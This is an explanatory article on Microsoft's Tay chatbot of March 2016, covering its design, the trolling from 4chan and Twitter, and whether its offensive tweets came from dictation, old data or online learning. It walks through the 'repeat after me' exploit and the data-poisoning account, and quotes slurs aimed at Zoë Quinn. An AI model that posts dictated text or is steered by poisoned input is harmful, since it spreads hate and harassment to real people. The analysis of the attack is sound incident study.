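# Microsoft's Tay chatbot and its shutdown in March 2016

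## What Tay was and how it was meant to work

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about sixteen hours. A week later it briefly came back online by accident, and Microsoft took it down again. The episode comes up in arguments about AI safety because it looks like a clear case of people switching off an AI system that misbehaved.

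### Persona, services and features

Microsoft's Technology and Research division built Tay with the team behind its search engine, Bing. The company said on the bot's website, as quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, that Tay's purpose was research on "conversational understanding". It aimed the bot at Americans aged 18 to 24, whom it called "the dominant users of mobile social chat services in the U.S."

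Kati London, the Microsoft researcher who led Tay's development, told BuzzFeed News that the bot was "really designed to be entertainment". A company spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) the same on launch day, and added that whatever the bot learned would "inform future products". The two aims were compatible, since a bot that amused people would keep them talking and give the researchers the conversations they wanted.

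CNNMoney introduced Tay as a sassy 19-year-old who liked cookies. Gina Neff and Peter Nagy, who studied how Twitter users talked about the bot, describe the persona as an American woman aged 18 to 24 who knew slang and popular culture. In *Talking to Bots* (2016), they note that reporters who tried it in the first hours found it funny, rude, and at times confusing in the way a real teenager can be. CNNMoney's reporter noticed two signs that Tay was a bot. It sent long replies within a second, and a quick run of unrelated questions confused it.

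People could chat with Tay on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, and CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* also lists Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. On Twitter, anyone could start a chat by addressing a tweet to @TayandYou. After a while the bot would suggest moving to direct messages, but CIO's *Microsoft's Millennial Twitter chatbot is both totes cringey and epically awesome* found it much less responsive there and advised readers to keep their chats public. The ordinary way of using Tay on Twitter therefore made its answers public. Neff and Nagy give a total of more than 93,000 tweets. Over Tay's sixteen hours in public, that is more than one and a half tweets a second, far too many for staff to read before they went out.

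Business Insider's *Microsoft just launched an artificial intelligence bot for teens* lists jokes, stories, "would you rather" and rating pictures as features of Tay. Neff and Nagy add horoscopes and the game Two Truths and a Lie. Microsoft invited users to send selfies, on which Tay would make "fun but honest comments". Tay also kept track of details that users shared, which CIO lists as nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. Users could delete this profile, but Microsoft reserved the right to keep anonymised conversations for up to a year.

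### How a chatbot of 2016 formed a reply

Designers at the time had three main ways of turning a message into a reply, and many systems mixed them. The invented message "i failed my driving test today" can illustrate all three.

A rule-based reply is an answer that a programmer fixed in advance for messages matching a pattern. For example, a chatbot might answer "Oh no! What went wrong?" to any message that starts with "I failed my". Eliza, the chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, used more elaborate rules. As Neff and Nagy describe it, the program picked out the most important keywords in a message, established the context around them, and chose a rule for rephrasing what the user had written. If a user wrote "I failed my driving test", it could have answered "Why do you think you failed your driving test?" Rules give the programmer close control over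 the output, but people soon write things that no pattern anticipates.

A retrieval system answers a message by finding a similar one in its store of past exchanges and reusing the reply. Suppose the store holds an exchange in which somebody wrote "failed my driving test AGAIN" and a friend replied "parallel parking got me too, third time lucky". When a user sends a similar message, the bot sends the friend's reply. It sounds human because a person wrote it, but it also falsely implies that the bot has tried to park a car. The quality of such a system depends on what is in the store and how well the program ranks the candidates it finds.

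The remaining method is to have a trained model write new text. The developers train the model beforehand on a large number of conversations, and it then composes its answer one word at a time, giving each possible next word a probability that depends on the user's message and on the words already chosen. For a message Q and a reply R made up of the words r₁ to rₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

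p(R | Q) = p(r₁ | Q) × p(r₂ | Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

The result might be "oh no, you will pass next time", a sentence that need not appear in the training data. Such a model can respond on any subject, but the models of those years did so poorly. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports how human judges scored replies from 0 (irrelevant or cold, likely to end the chat) to 2 (engaging). Retrieval alone averaged 0.87. The neural text generator alone averaged 0.40, and two in three of its replies scored zero. Together they averaged 1.09, so the generator was useful mainly as a supplement, for subjects on which the store had no good reply.

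All three methods can stay unchanged after release. Online learning means changing a model's behaviour from new messages while it is in use, as opposed to training it beforehand. For example, if the bot remarks on somebody's failed driving test and a user answers "then take the bus lol", a retrieval system can add this exchange to its store and may then tell the next person who reports a failed test to take the bus. A system that generates text adjusts the numbers inside its model so that such an answer becomes slightly more probable. One message hardly changes the model, but thousands of similar ones might. Rules change only when a programmer edits them.

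Online learning would let one group of users alter, within hours, the answers that strangers receive. It is easily confused with personalisation, in which a bot stores details such as a user's nickname and favourite food and changes its answers only to that user. Developers can also collect conversations, clean them and retrain the model weeks later, but the bot that people are talking to does not change in the meantime.

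### XiaoIce

Microsoft launched Tay's predecessor, XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, in China in May 2014. Neff and Nagy write that Microsoft based Tay on the same technology. XiaoIce was a retrieval system, as defined above. Yongdong Wang, the manager whose group built it, described the principle in the Nautilus essay *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016), two months before Tay's launch. He wrote that when two people chat, a similar conversation has probably taken place before, and "we just have to find it". He called XiaoIce a big-data project on top of the Bing search engine.

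Wang calls the stored exchanges conversational scenarios. He claimed that XiaoIce's scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations but did not explain how he had measured this. He also wrote that 26 percent of the data in the core chat software came from XiaoIce's conversations with people, and that the bot had therefore entered a "self-learning" loop in which each conversation gave it more exchanges to draw on.

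Zhou and colleagues, who worked on the system at Microsoft, later described the procedure. Before exchanges go into the store, a filter removes any that contain personal information, inappropriate content or spelling mistakes, or that do not suit the persona. When a message arrives, the program first adds any missing context, so that "it was awful" becomes "the driving test was awful". It then searches the store for up to 400 candidate replies, by keywords and by similarity of meaning. A ranking model scores each candidate on how well it fits the message, the conversation so far and the persona, and on how closely the stored message resembles the new one. The program picks at random among the candidates above a set score. Wang was proud that a user who asked XiaoIce the same question three times in a row got three different answers, and the random choice helps to explain this. If the search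 finds nothing usable, or the user's message contains improper content, the program uses what the team calls an editorial response, a line that staff wrote in advance.

The program handled photos in much the same way. It compared a user's picture with pictures from social networks that people had commented on, took the comments on up to three of the most similar ones as candidates, and ranked them together with captions from a text generator. The aim was to banter about the picture rather than describe it. If a tourist is posing at the Leaning Tower of Pisa, for example, the engineers consider an offer to help hold up the tower a good comment. Neff and Nagy present Tay's remarks on selfies as an extension of this ability.

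XiaoIce's designers measured success by the average number of turns in a conversation. Wang gave the average as 23, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for an ordinary digital assistant. This measure rewards replies that keep a person writing, whatever the subject.

Published figures for XiaoIce's size disagree. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote after Tay's shutdown that some 40 million people were using it, as the BBC's *Tay* reported. The technology site Ars Technica reported more than 40 million conversations since late 2014. Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations, while Fortune (2016) reported 15 million people on the social network Weibo. The user figures may be compatible, since they could cover different platforms and define users differently. The conversation figures cannot both be right, because one is 250 times the other. Wang and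 Zhou et al. both support 10 billion, and Ars Technica's number may be a slip for Lee's 40 million people. XiaoIce was a large, established service by any of these counts, and Lee said that the good experience with it led Microsoft to try a similar bot elsewhere.

Tay resembled XiaoIce, but it is uncertain how much of XiaoIce's technology it used. Lee wrote only of "an AI like this". Neff and Nagy say the two bots shared a technology, but they studied users' reactions and state that they did not set out to show how Tay worked. If Tay ran on XiaoIce's engine as it stood in early 2016, most of its conversation probably came from retrieval, because XiaoIce began as a retrieval system and gained its neural text generator only with the fifth generation, which Microsoft launched in 2017.

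### What Microsoft disclosed about Tay's design

Microsoft explained how Tay worked in a few sentences on the bot's website. It said it had built Tay "by mining relevant public data" and by using AI together with "editorial" from a staff that included improvisational comedians. The primary source was the public data, which Microsoft had anonymised. BuzzFeed News described this data as the web chatter of some 18- to 24-year-olds and reported that Microsoft declined to name the comedians.

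These statements are compatible with several designs. Mined conversations can be stored and retrieved as replies, or used to train a model that writes its own text. CNNMoney reported Microsoft's explanation that Tay's responses were "mined from public data", which taken literally describes retrieval, and concluded that the bot was not preprogrammed. The comedians' contribution makes that conclusion doubtful. In XiaoIce, an editorial response was a prepared line, and if "editorial" meant the same for Tay, some of its replies were scripted. Entrepreneur recorded one reply that sounds scripted. When a user asked who had created Tay, the bot named a team of scientists at Microsoft and added, "They're what u would call my parents", though nobody outside the company can confirm that a comedian wrote this.

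The best-known sentence about learning on Tay's website is "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", but quotations often leave out the rest of it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". The full sentence promises personalisation, and other statements from the launch also suggest it. A copy of the website's text on Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new products, mentions "a simple profile" for each user, and Fortune wrote that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Walker (2016), in the magazine Reason, quotes one of the developers as telling BuzzFeed that Tay got smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". The website also said that conversations were kept for up to a year to improve the service, and ordinary retraining at a later date would serve that purpose.

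Microsoft's launch statements are too vague to settle whether Tay learned online in the strict sense, where one user's messages change the answers that another user gets. Many journalists understood that it did, and they may have been right. Snopes wrote that Microsoft had programmed Tay to rework the replies it received into new thoughts and sentences, and the BBC wrote that the bot was designed to learn from its interactions with people on Twitter.

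Microsoft has never published Tay's model, learning procedure or logs. Without the model, outsiders do not know whether Tay retrieved its replies, generated them or did both. Without the learning procedure, they do not know whether users' messages altered the bot at all or, if they did, how soon and after what filtering. The logs would link each tweet to the message and mechanism behind it. Entrepreneur remarked on the lack of technical detail at the time of the launch. Microsoft's engineers eventually described XiaoIce in a long paper, but there is no equivalent for Tay. Snopes noted that by 31 March 2016 Tay's tweets were no longer visible and the account was protected. Anyone who wants to explain a particular tweet has to work from screenshots and press reports, and infer from the wording how the bot produced it.

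## How users organised against Tay on 23 March 2016

Within hours of Tay's launch, people on Twitter and anonymous forums were testing what they could make it say. That evening, a Twitter user found a command that made it post any text a user chose. Russell Thomas reconstructed the order of events from tweets and forum threads for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), without access to Microsoft's code or records. As he found more evidence, he made several corrections to his post, mostly about how the software worked, but he did not change the times he gave for events.

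### From the first tweet to the last

According to Thomas, somebody opened the first thread about Tay at 11:00 on 23 March on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Thomas reports that at about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever text the user sent next, and that at 16:55 a 4chan user posted instructions for the command on /pol/, with a demonstration that it worked.

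Thomas does not name a time zone for these events, though he labels several updates to his post as Pacific time. *Tay AI*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of internet culture Know Your Meme, puts the first /pol/ post at about 2 pm "E.S.T." The two sources agree if Thomas's 11:00 is Pacific time, which is three hours behind Eastern, and "E.S.T." means local Eastern time. The East Coast was on daylight time by then, but people often use the abbreviation year-round.

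The time of the first tweet is harder to establish. Know Your Meme gives 8:14 am without a time zone. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that Tay signed off just past midnight, about sixteen hours later if both times are in the same zone. The Verge probably meant Eastern time, which it uses to stamp its updates. Wired, as quoted by Thomas, wrote that Tay went offline "by the evening". This supports Eastern time, because just past midnight in New York is just past nine in California, where Wired has its offices, and "evening" would be an odd word for midnight.

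In Eastern time, the day then looks like this:

| Eastern time | Time since first tweet | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 am | 0 | Tay sends its first tweet |
| about 2 pm | about 5 h 45 min | The first thread about Tay opens on /pol/ |
| about 7:50 pm | about 11 h 35 min | A Twitter user finds "repeat after me" |
| 7:55 pm | about 11 h 40 min | A 4chan user posts instructions on /pol/ |
| just past midnight | about 16 h | Tay sends its last tweet of the day |

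The press was slow to notice the abuse. At 2:46 pm Eastern, 45 minutes after the /pol/ thread opened, *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) still described Tay in Fortune as a bot that kept cracking jokes. This doesn't prove that there was no abuse by then, since Vanian may have finished the article some time before it was published.

/pol/ users had nearly six hours with Tay before anyone there posted the instructions, and a little over four hours afterwards. At its average rate of roughly 6,000 tweets an hour, Tay would have sent about 70,000 tweets before the instructions appeared and 25,000 after. These figures are rough because nobody outside Microsoft knows how the traffic varied during the day. The press reports also don't give the hour of the last offensive tweet.

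### How the abuse spread

Before users found the command, they worked by trial and error, sending Tay something provocative, reading the answer and trying again. According to Know Your Meme, people on /pol/ wrote to Tay about the board's favourite themes, including the claim that Hitler did nothing wrong, and began posting screenshots of the results almost immediately. The thread received 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots. Some of the screenshots came from Kik and GroupMe, so part of the abuse took place outside Twitter. Thomas saw no evidence in the threads that anyone understood how Tay worked internally, and he describes the trolling in these hours as essentially random.

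Persistent users did not always succeed. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) describes a sustained effort to make Tay support Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in the games industry that brought heavy online abuse on several women. One user got the answer "i think i do". Tay then began answering questions about Gamergate with a few almost identical lines condemning it, which the Post took as a sign that Microsoft's staff had intervened.

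Users could get round Tay's evasive answers with the command "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a Twitter user trying to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues, and the user switched to "repeat after me". According to BuzzFeed News, many of the worst examples followed the same pattern. Its reporter Alex Kantrowitz gave a similar account on Alabama Public Radio (2016), linking the use of the repeat game to people's frustration with Tay's answers. Once the instructions were on /pol/, a reader could dictate an offensive tweet at the first attempt without any skill.

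Users also abused Tay's photo feature. The bot could circle a face in a picture and add a comment, and BuzzFeed News reproduces an example in which someone sent it a picture of Hitler.

Some people joined in without help from a forum. Tay's replies were public, so anyone who saw a successful provocation could copy it. BuzzFeed News reports that others, including the user in its example, took part after noticing what Tay could be made to post.

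Thomas found that trolls retweeted the statements they had dictated to Tay, or posted screenshots of them on Twitter and 4chan. A reader who opened a dictated tweet on Twitter could see the prompt above it and recognise the trick, but a screenshot of the tweet alone made it look as if Tay had come up with the statement by itself. Thomas suspected that some of the images in Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* came from trolls' posts, not from the original conversations. If so, readers could not tell from those images whether "repeat after me" had come first. Business Insider did warn that users had dictated some, but not all, of the tweets, and said that a tweet calling for genocide had apparently come about this way.

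One widely shared post of 24 March, which The Verge embedded in its article, arranged other screenshots so that Tay appeared to go from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in less than a day. The Verge searched the bot's tweets and found no such steady descent. Over about fifteen hours, Tay had called feminism a cult and a cancer and had also said it loved feminism.

News sites repeated the same few examples to a much larger audience. The Guardian picked out a tweet in which Tay linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler, and both The Verge and The Washington Post repeated it. Thomas joked that the New York Times had just summarised the articles in The Guardian and Business Insider. The amount of coverage is therefore a poor guide to the number of offensive tweets. Gizmodo said that some of the surviving screenshots might be forgeries, although Microsoft's acknowledgement of the trolling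 suggested that things really had gone wrong.

### How many tweets and followers

The published counts differ partly because people made them on different dates:

| Date of count | Tweets | Followers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2016 | more than 96,000 | more than 50,000 | MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) |
| 30 March 2016 | not given | more than 200,000 | Fortune (2016) |
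| end of April 2016 | about 93,000 | about 189,000 | Neff and Nagy |

The Verge also reported on 24 March that Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) repeats that figure and dates all of the tweets to the sixteen hours between Tay's first message and its last.

The April figure is probably lower because Microsoft deleted tweets, which removed them from the account's total. The difference of about 3,000 does not show how many tweets were offensive. According to Know Your Meme, Tay sent another 4,200 tweets during its accidental return on 30 March, which would have raised the total unless Microsoft deleted them too. Microsoft may also have deleted harmless tweets or missed offensive ones.

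MIT Technology Review published its follower count for Tay after the bot had signed off, so most of the 200,000 or more accounts following it on 30 March had joined after the first day. Many of these people had probably heard of Tay through the news and screenshots and had never seen it in operation.

### The abuse of Zoë Quinn

Some of Tay's offensive tweets were about real people. On the night of 23 to 24 March, the game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of harassment since Gamergate, posted a screenshot in which Tay called Quinn a "whore". The Washington Post reported that another user had prompted the insult.

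*Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reproduces Quinn's response, which began "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me". Quinn blamed "content-neutral algorithms" and wrote that designers had failed if they did not ask how their product could be used to hurt someone. Microsoft deleted the insult and many other tweets, but Ingram noted that screenshots of many deleted tweets were still circulating. News sites reprinted one of these screenshots, Quinn's own, as an example of the abuse.

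How a tweet originated matters less to its target than to an engineer. Whether a user dictated the insult word for word or prompted it with a leading question, Quinn's name and the slur appeared together on a public account with tens of thousands of followers.

### Was it a "coordinated attack"?

Microsoft blamed organised users from the start. On 24 March it spoke of a "coordinated effort" to make Tay respond inappropriately. The next day Peter Lee, its head of research, wrote in a blog post that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site).

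Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, rejected the first of these statements the day it came out. He accepted that some of the trolls might have worked together, but thought that posting rude jokes at a chatbot took no coordination. He argued that outsiders constantly mistake a subculture's spontaneous habits for a conspiracy. This was a general argument, and his article does not examine any forum threads.

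The threads partly support Microsoft's account. People on /pol/ had a common target and a place to compare results, and at 7:55 pm one of them explained to the rest how to make Tay post anything. Neff and Nagy summarise a 24 March report by the news site Fusion, which found that users of /pol/ and a second forum, 8chan, shared screenshots of private conversations with Tay and told each other how to use the repeat feature. This confirms independently of Thomas that people passed on the method. The summary does not give the number of people who took part on either forum.

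A 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says that a 4chan post linked to Tay's account a few hours after the launch and encouraged users to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. If the first thread opened with this appeal, that would be strong evidence that users coordinated from the early afternoon. However, Know Your Meme says only that the first post told the board about Tay, and the thread's title, which Thomas records as "Tay - New AI from Microsoft", is neutral. The appeal may have come in a later post, or the article may be describing the general mood of the thread.

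Other evidence suggests that much of the abuse was improvised. Users of /pol/ probably would not have spent almost six hours on random provocations if they had planned from the start to exploit the command. According to Thomas, a Twitter user found the command by chance. Instructions appeared on /pol/ within five minutes, which suggests that someone there was watching Tay's replies closely or that the person who found the command also wrote the post. Either could have happened without a leader or a division of tasks.

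"Coordinated" is therefore a fair word for the forum activity that evening, in the sense that people chose the same target and shared a method that worked, but it is misleading if it suggests that a single group planned the whole day's abuse in advance. Lee's phrase is also hard to test because he did not say which vulnerability he meant, as The Washington Post pointed out. If he meant the repeat command, the attack he described began at about 7:50 pm, by Thomas's account, and did not include the afternoon's trolling.

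The number of participants is unknown. /pol/ required neither membership nor a real name, so the 315 replies in the first thread could have come from far fewer people. But some readers may have followed the instructions without posting, and Thomas also mentions later threads. The press estimates are vague. Fortune (2016) wrote that "many" of the pranksters came from 4chan and 8chan, while BuzzFeed News spoke of "factions" from both. Neff and Nagy refer to "a group of organized users", but they analysed 1,000 tweets commenting on Tay, which cannot show who sent the offensive prompts.

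It is equally unclear how many of the offensive tweets came from people outside the forums. A Twitter name does not show whether its owner had read about Tay on /pol/, in a friend's retweet or in the news. Microsoft's logs would show how often people used the command in each hour, though not where each user had learned of it. A sudden jump soon after 7:55 pm would suggest that the /pol/ post had brought in many of these users, while heavy use earlier in the day would mean that the command was already well known on Twitter.

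## What produced the offensive tweets: copying, old data or learning

The usual account of Tay is that users taught it to be racist. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), published four days after the launch, is typical. It says that Tay at first only repeated what trolls told it, but soon "learned" to say such things "without a human goading her to do so".

The usual account combines two claims that need different evidence: that Tay copied what users told it to say, and that it learned from them. Tay could repeat a sentence on request without learning anything. Showing that it learned from its conversations would require an offensive reply to someone who had not asked for one, and some trace of that reply in earlier users' messages. The account also leaves out a third possibility, that the offensive material may already have been in the data Microsoft collected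 before the launch.

### Copying on command

The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer described the exchange in *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on his blog, flyingpenguin. A user sent Tay the words "repeat after me", and Tay answered that it would do its best. The user then sent some text, and Tay posted the same text instead of looking for a reply as it normally would. If a user had sent "parallel parking should be illegal", Tay would have tweeted it regardless of what its data contained or what other people had told it, so a dictated tweet is not evidence of what Tay had learned.

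Ottenheimer attributed nearly all the offensive tweets to this mechanism, writing that he had analysed "tens of thousands" and that the cause was "almost always dictation". He urged readers to ask for the whole thread whenever somebody cited an objectionable tweet, which was easy to check at the time because users had not deleted their prompts. He compared the command to a test card that a shop's payment terminal still accepts in place of real money, and that somebody was bound to share eventually.

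It is unclear what Ottenheimer counted. If he meant tens of thousands of objectionable tweets, the number is hard to believe, because Tay probably sent only about 25,000 tweets in total after a user found the command. More likely, he read tens of thousands of tweets of every kind and concluded that users had dictated almost all the objectionable ones. In that case, he gave no figure for how many were objectionable. He published some public and private sessions but called them a "small non-random sample", so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it was.

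Ottenheimer also cited The Verge, which had searched Tay's tweets and found that "many of the bot's nastiest utterances" came from copying users. That is a weaker claim than "almost always", and The Verge added that some of the weirder tweets had come out unprompted. Ottenheimer left that sentence out, although he did discuss the main example. Still, both attributed many of the worst tweets to the command, so copying is the best-supported explanation for those, even though neither published a count.

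### Thomas's leftover rule

Russell Thomas started from Ottenheimer's discovery, so the two men's findings are not independent. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space, he argued that "repeat after me" was too much like an order to have come out of a system for casual chat, and concluded that a programmer had written the behaviour in as a rule. He guessed that the rule dated from early development, when only engineers talked to Tay and wanted a quick way to feed it a phrase and see what happened next. He thought Microsoft's quality assurance should have caught it before release.

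A reader's comment then pointed him to a possible source. Chatbots written in AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), a language for rule-based replies, had offered a similar feature in chat rooms in the late 1990s. The pattern in an AIML rule can contain a wildcard that matches any words, and the reply can repeat those words to the user. ALICE, an older AIML chatbot, has open-source rules that anyone can reuse.

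In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas looked up the relevant rules in a set derived from the ALICE version of September 2001. He also typed the phrases into a live copy of the bot. His results compare with Tay's behaviour as follows:

| User's phrase | ALICE rules derived from the 2001 version | Live copy of ALICE | Tay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "repeat after me" | Declines to play word games and asks for a conversation | Answers only "..." | Agrees, then posts the user's next message |
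| "repeat this", followed by some text | Returns the text | Returns the text | Unknown |

The comparison does not establish Thomas's inference that Tay used ALICE's rules or a similar library. ALICE rejects the phrase that worked on Tay. It also repeats words from the same message as the command, while Tay, as Ottenheimer describes it, acknowledged the command and copied the message that followed. Microsoft's programmers could have altered an ALICE rule, but they could just as easily have written their own, because a repeat command takes only a few lines of code.

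Ottenheimer called Thomas's work "scientific proof", which Thomas did not claim. The work does show that repeat commands were a familiar feature of rule-based chatbots long before Tay. This makes it more likely that someone at Microsoft wrote the command by hand than that Tay learned it from data.

An update to Thomas's main post bears more directly on whether Tay learned from its users. After some searching, Thomas had found no evidence that Tay reused any dictated text later. It seemed to have repeated each text only in response to the command. He now thought he had been wrong to write that the command did lasting damage by adding each dictated text to Tay's language system, where the words could turn up again in later conversations, so that the more the trolls used them, the more Tay did too.

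Thomas's search found nothing, but this is weak evidence because he did not say how many tweets he had checked. Microsoft was also deleting tweets during those days. If Tay recombined words, it could have reused part of a dictated sentence in a form that he would not have recognised. But if the slogans had entered Tay's general stock of replies that evening, some of them should have appeared word for word in front of users who had not asked for them. Many people were collecting Tay's worst tweets and would have been keen to find a clear case.

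### Replies from old data

The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity thought Tay "was toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". His blog post *TayAndYou*, published by 26 March 2016, shows a seemingly witty reply from Tay that duplicates a response from a month earlier. He expected that most of the replies that had drawn attention, whether witty or offensive, would also turn out to be near-repeats of older text.

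A reply that is older than the bot cannot have originated with the people who talked to Tay on 23 March. A retrieval system produces such duplicates by design. Merity thought it more likely that Tay generated its text with a recurrent neural network, though he admitted that this was speculation. In such a network, duplicates are a sign of overfitting, which means that the model fits its training data so closely that it reproduces whole sentences from it. Retrieval is the simpler explanation if Tay shared XiaoIce's engine. Under either explanation, the words come from the data that Microsoft collected.

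Merity uses a conversational model from Google to show how training data affects a chatbot's replies. When Google's researchers trained it on film and television subtitles and asked it what was immoral, it answered "the fact that you have a child". The press gave such lines a lot of attention, but Merity regards them as little more than film quotes. After a person mentioned Linux to a version trained on IT help desk conversations, it produced a question about whether the system was Windows XP or Windows 7.

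An anonymous comment under Thomas's post also suggests retrieval. The commenter claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages at Microsoft Research, called it "a search engine", and said it deserved no more blame than Google's search engine does after a "googlebomb". In a googlebomb, people place links around the web so that the search engine returns a page of their choosing. Thomas found the comment believable but could not confirm it, and somebody who left early might not know the final design. The comparison also leaves room for influence by users, because if they could do something similar to Tay, they could change its answers to others.

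Merity published little of his evidence. The pair he presents involves a witty reply, and for the offensive ones he says what readers will "likely find" without giving a count. A match with an older tweet can also mislead, because a user on 23 March could have repeated a month-old joke to Tay. Matches between long, odd sentences are better evidence than matches between short ones because they are less likely to be coincidences. According to The Verge, Microsoft said it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" its public data, so offensive lines must have got through the cleaning if Merity is right. That could easily happen in a large collection, but he could not check because he had no access to the data.

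He was more cautious about online learning, writing only that it was "entirely possible" that Tay did none. The duplicates support this only in that online learning isn't needed to explain them. They do not rule it out, because a retrieval system can draw on a month-old store and still add the day's conversations to it.

### Online learning and data poisoning

If Tay did learn online, users could have changed its behaviour on purpose. Security specialists call this data poisoning, which means feeding a learning system chosen examples so that it behaves as the attacker wants. Thomas accepts that this can happen to chatbots. He quotes a developer who wrote on the forum Hacker News that their own bot had become "casually racist" a day or two after going live. The developer used the logs to trace the problem to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later the bot was much better, but it still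 occasionally said something racist.

The most direct evidence that something similar happened to Tay is Microsoft's statement of 24 March, in which the company wrote that "as it learns", some of the bot's responses were inappropriate and "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". This most naturally means that conversations had shaped the bot, but it could also describe tweets that users had dictated. Microsoft did not explain whether one user's messages had affected the replies to another.

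Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Microsoft had designed Tay to take text from its conversations and build it into personal responses and tweets. He thought "learning" was the wrong word for a process of "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words".

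Part of the disagreement is therefore about terminology. A bot that reuses one user's phrases in its replies to another does learn online in the sense defined earlier, even if crudely. Merity describes a very crude program of this general type, Mark V. Shaney, which posted on the discussion network Usenet in 1984. It chose each word according to how often that word had followed the previous few in its source text, so "once upon a" usually led to "time". If such a program adds users' messages to its source text, abusive messages make abusive continuations more likely. Hammond's description would settle the question if correct, but he gave no source for it.

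A common form of evidence for learning is a user's tweet followed by a similar one from Tay. Ethics Unwrapped reports that a user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that Tay soon asserted the same. The exchange would be equally expected if Tay had learned from the user, if somebody had dictated Tay's tweet, or if Tay tended to echo the person it was talking to. It would support online learning only if Tay had sent its tweet to somebody else without being told to, and Ethics Unwrapped does not identify the recipient.

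#### MITRE's entry

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has the most detailed version of the poisoning account. MITRE is an American non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, and ATLAS is its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry "Tay Poisoning" names 4chan users as the attackers and breaks the attack into four steps:

- The attackers reached Tay through Twitter messages.
- Tay used its interactions with users as training data, and the attackers exploited this feedback loop.
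- By using racist language and the "repeat after me" function over and over, they skewed Tay's dataset towards that language.
- Tay's algorithms began to generate such material, and Tay repeated it without prompting to "innocent users".

MITRE classifies the use of "repeat after me" as poisoning training data. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines that technique as one in which attackers modify the data a model uses, or the labels on that data, and so create a weakness that takes effect later. Dictating text to Tay would meet this definition only if Tay kept the text and learned from it, which is the claim that Thomas made and then withdrew.

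The entry gives no example of a tweet to an innocent user together with the earlier messages that supposedly caused it. Its four sources are the AI Incident Database, AVID (a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities), Peter Lee's blog post for Microsoft, and IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). The AI Incident Database's file on Tay is a collection of press reports and blog posts, including The Verge's article, which attributes many of the worst tweets to copying. Lee was in a position to know what had happened inside the system. But in his description of the attack, quoted in *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016), he mentions an unnamed "vulnerability" and no change to Tay's training data.

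An earlier version of the entry, on the *Case Studies Page* of the project that became ATLAS, already stated that coordinated users had poisoned Tay's training data. It cited only Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article, and it did not mention the "repeat after me" command. MITRE later added the command and the innocent users to the entry, and the only references it added were the two catalogues.

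MITRE lists Microsoft as the reporter of the incident, and Microsoft's security teams contributed other cases to the earlier page. If somebody at the company checked the Tay entry against internal records, it may be better founded than its references suggest, but MITRE does not say that anybody did.

In any case, Tay is still cited as an example of data poisoning. A July 2026 memorandum from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv (INSS, 2026) puts Tay first among the prominent real-world cases.

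### Two replies that nobody dictated

The explanations differ in the traces that they would leave, so it is possible to test them on single tweets:

| Explanation | What the user sent just before | What a wider search should find |
|---|---|---|
| Copying on command | "Repeat after me", then the words of the tweet | Nothing further |
| Retrieval from old data | An ordinary message | The same reply, or nearly the same, from before 23 March |
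| Generation from old data | An ordinary message | Similar words and phrases from before 23 March, but not necessarily the whole sentence |
| Online learning | An ordinary message | Similar text in what other users had sent Tay earlier that day |

The Ricky Gervais tweet is the best-documented case. According to The Verge, a user asked Tay during an unremarkable conversation whether the comedian was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas recovered the thread from Google's stored copy and concluded that the user had not used "repeat after me". The reply itself confirms this, because Tay answered the user's question instead of repeating the user's words.

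Ottenheimer dismissed the example as one of "a couple illogical sequences" and attributed it to "an invested attack". He gave no evidence of an attack, and The Guardian, which he quoted, called the conversation "fairly banal". The reply is certainly illogical, but dictation does not explain where its words came from.

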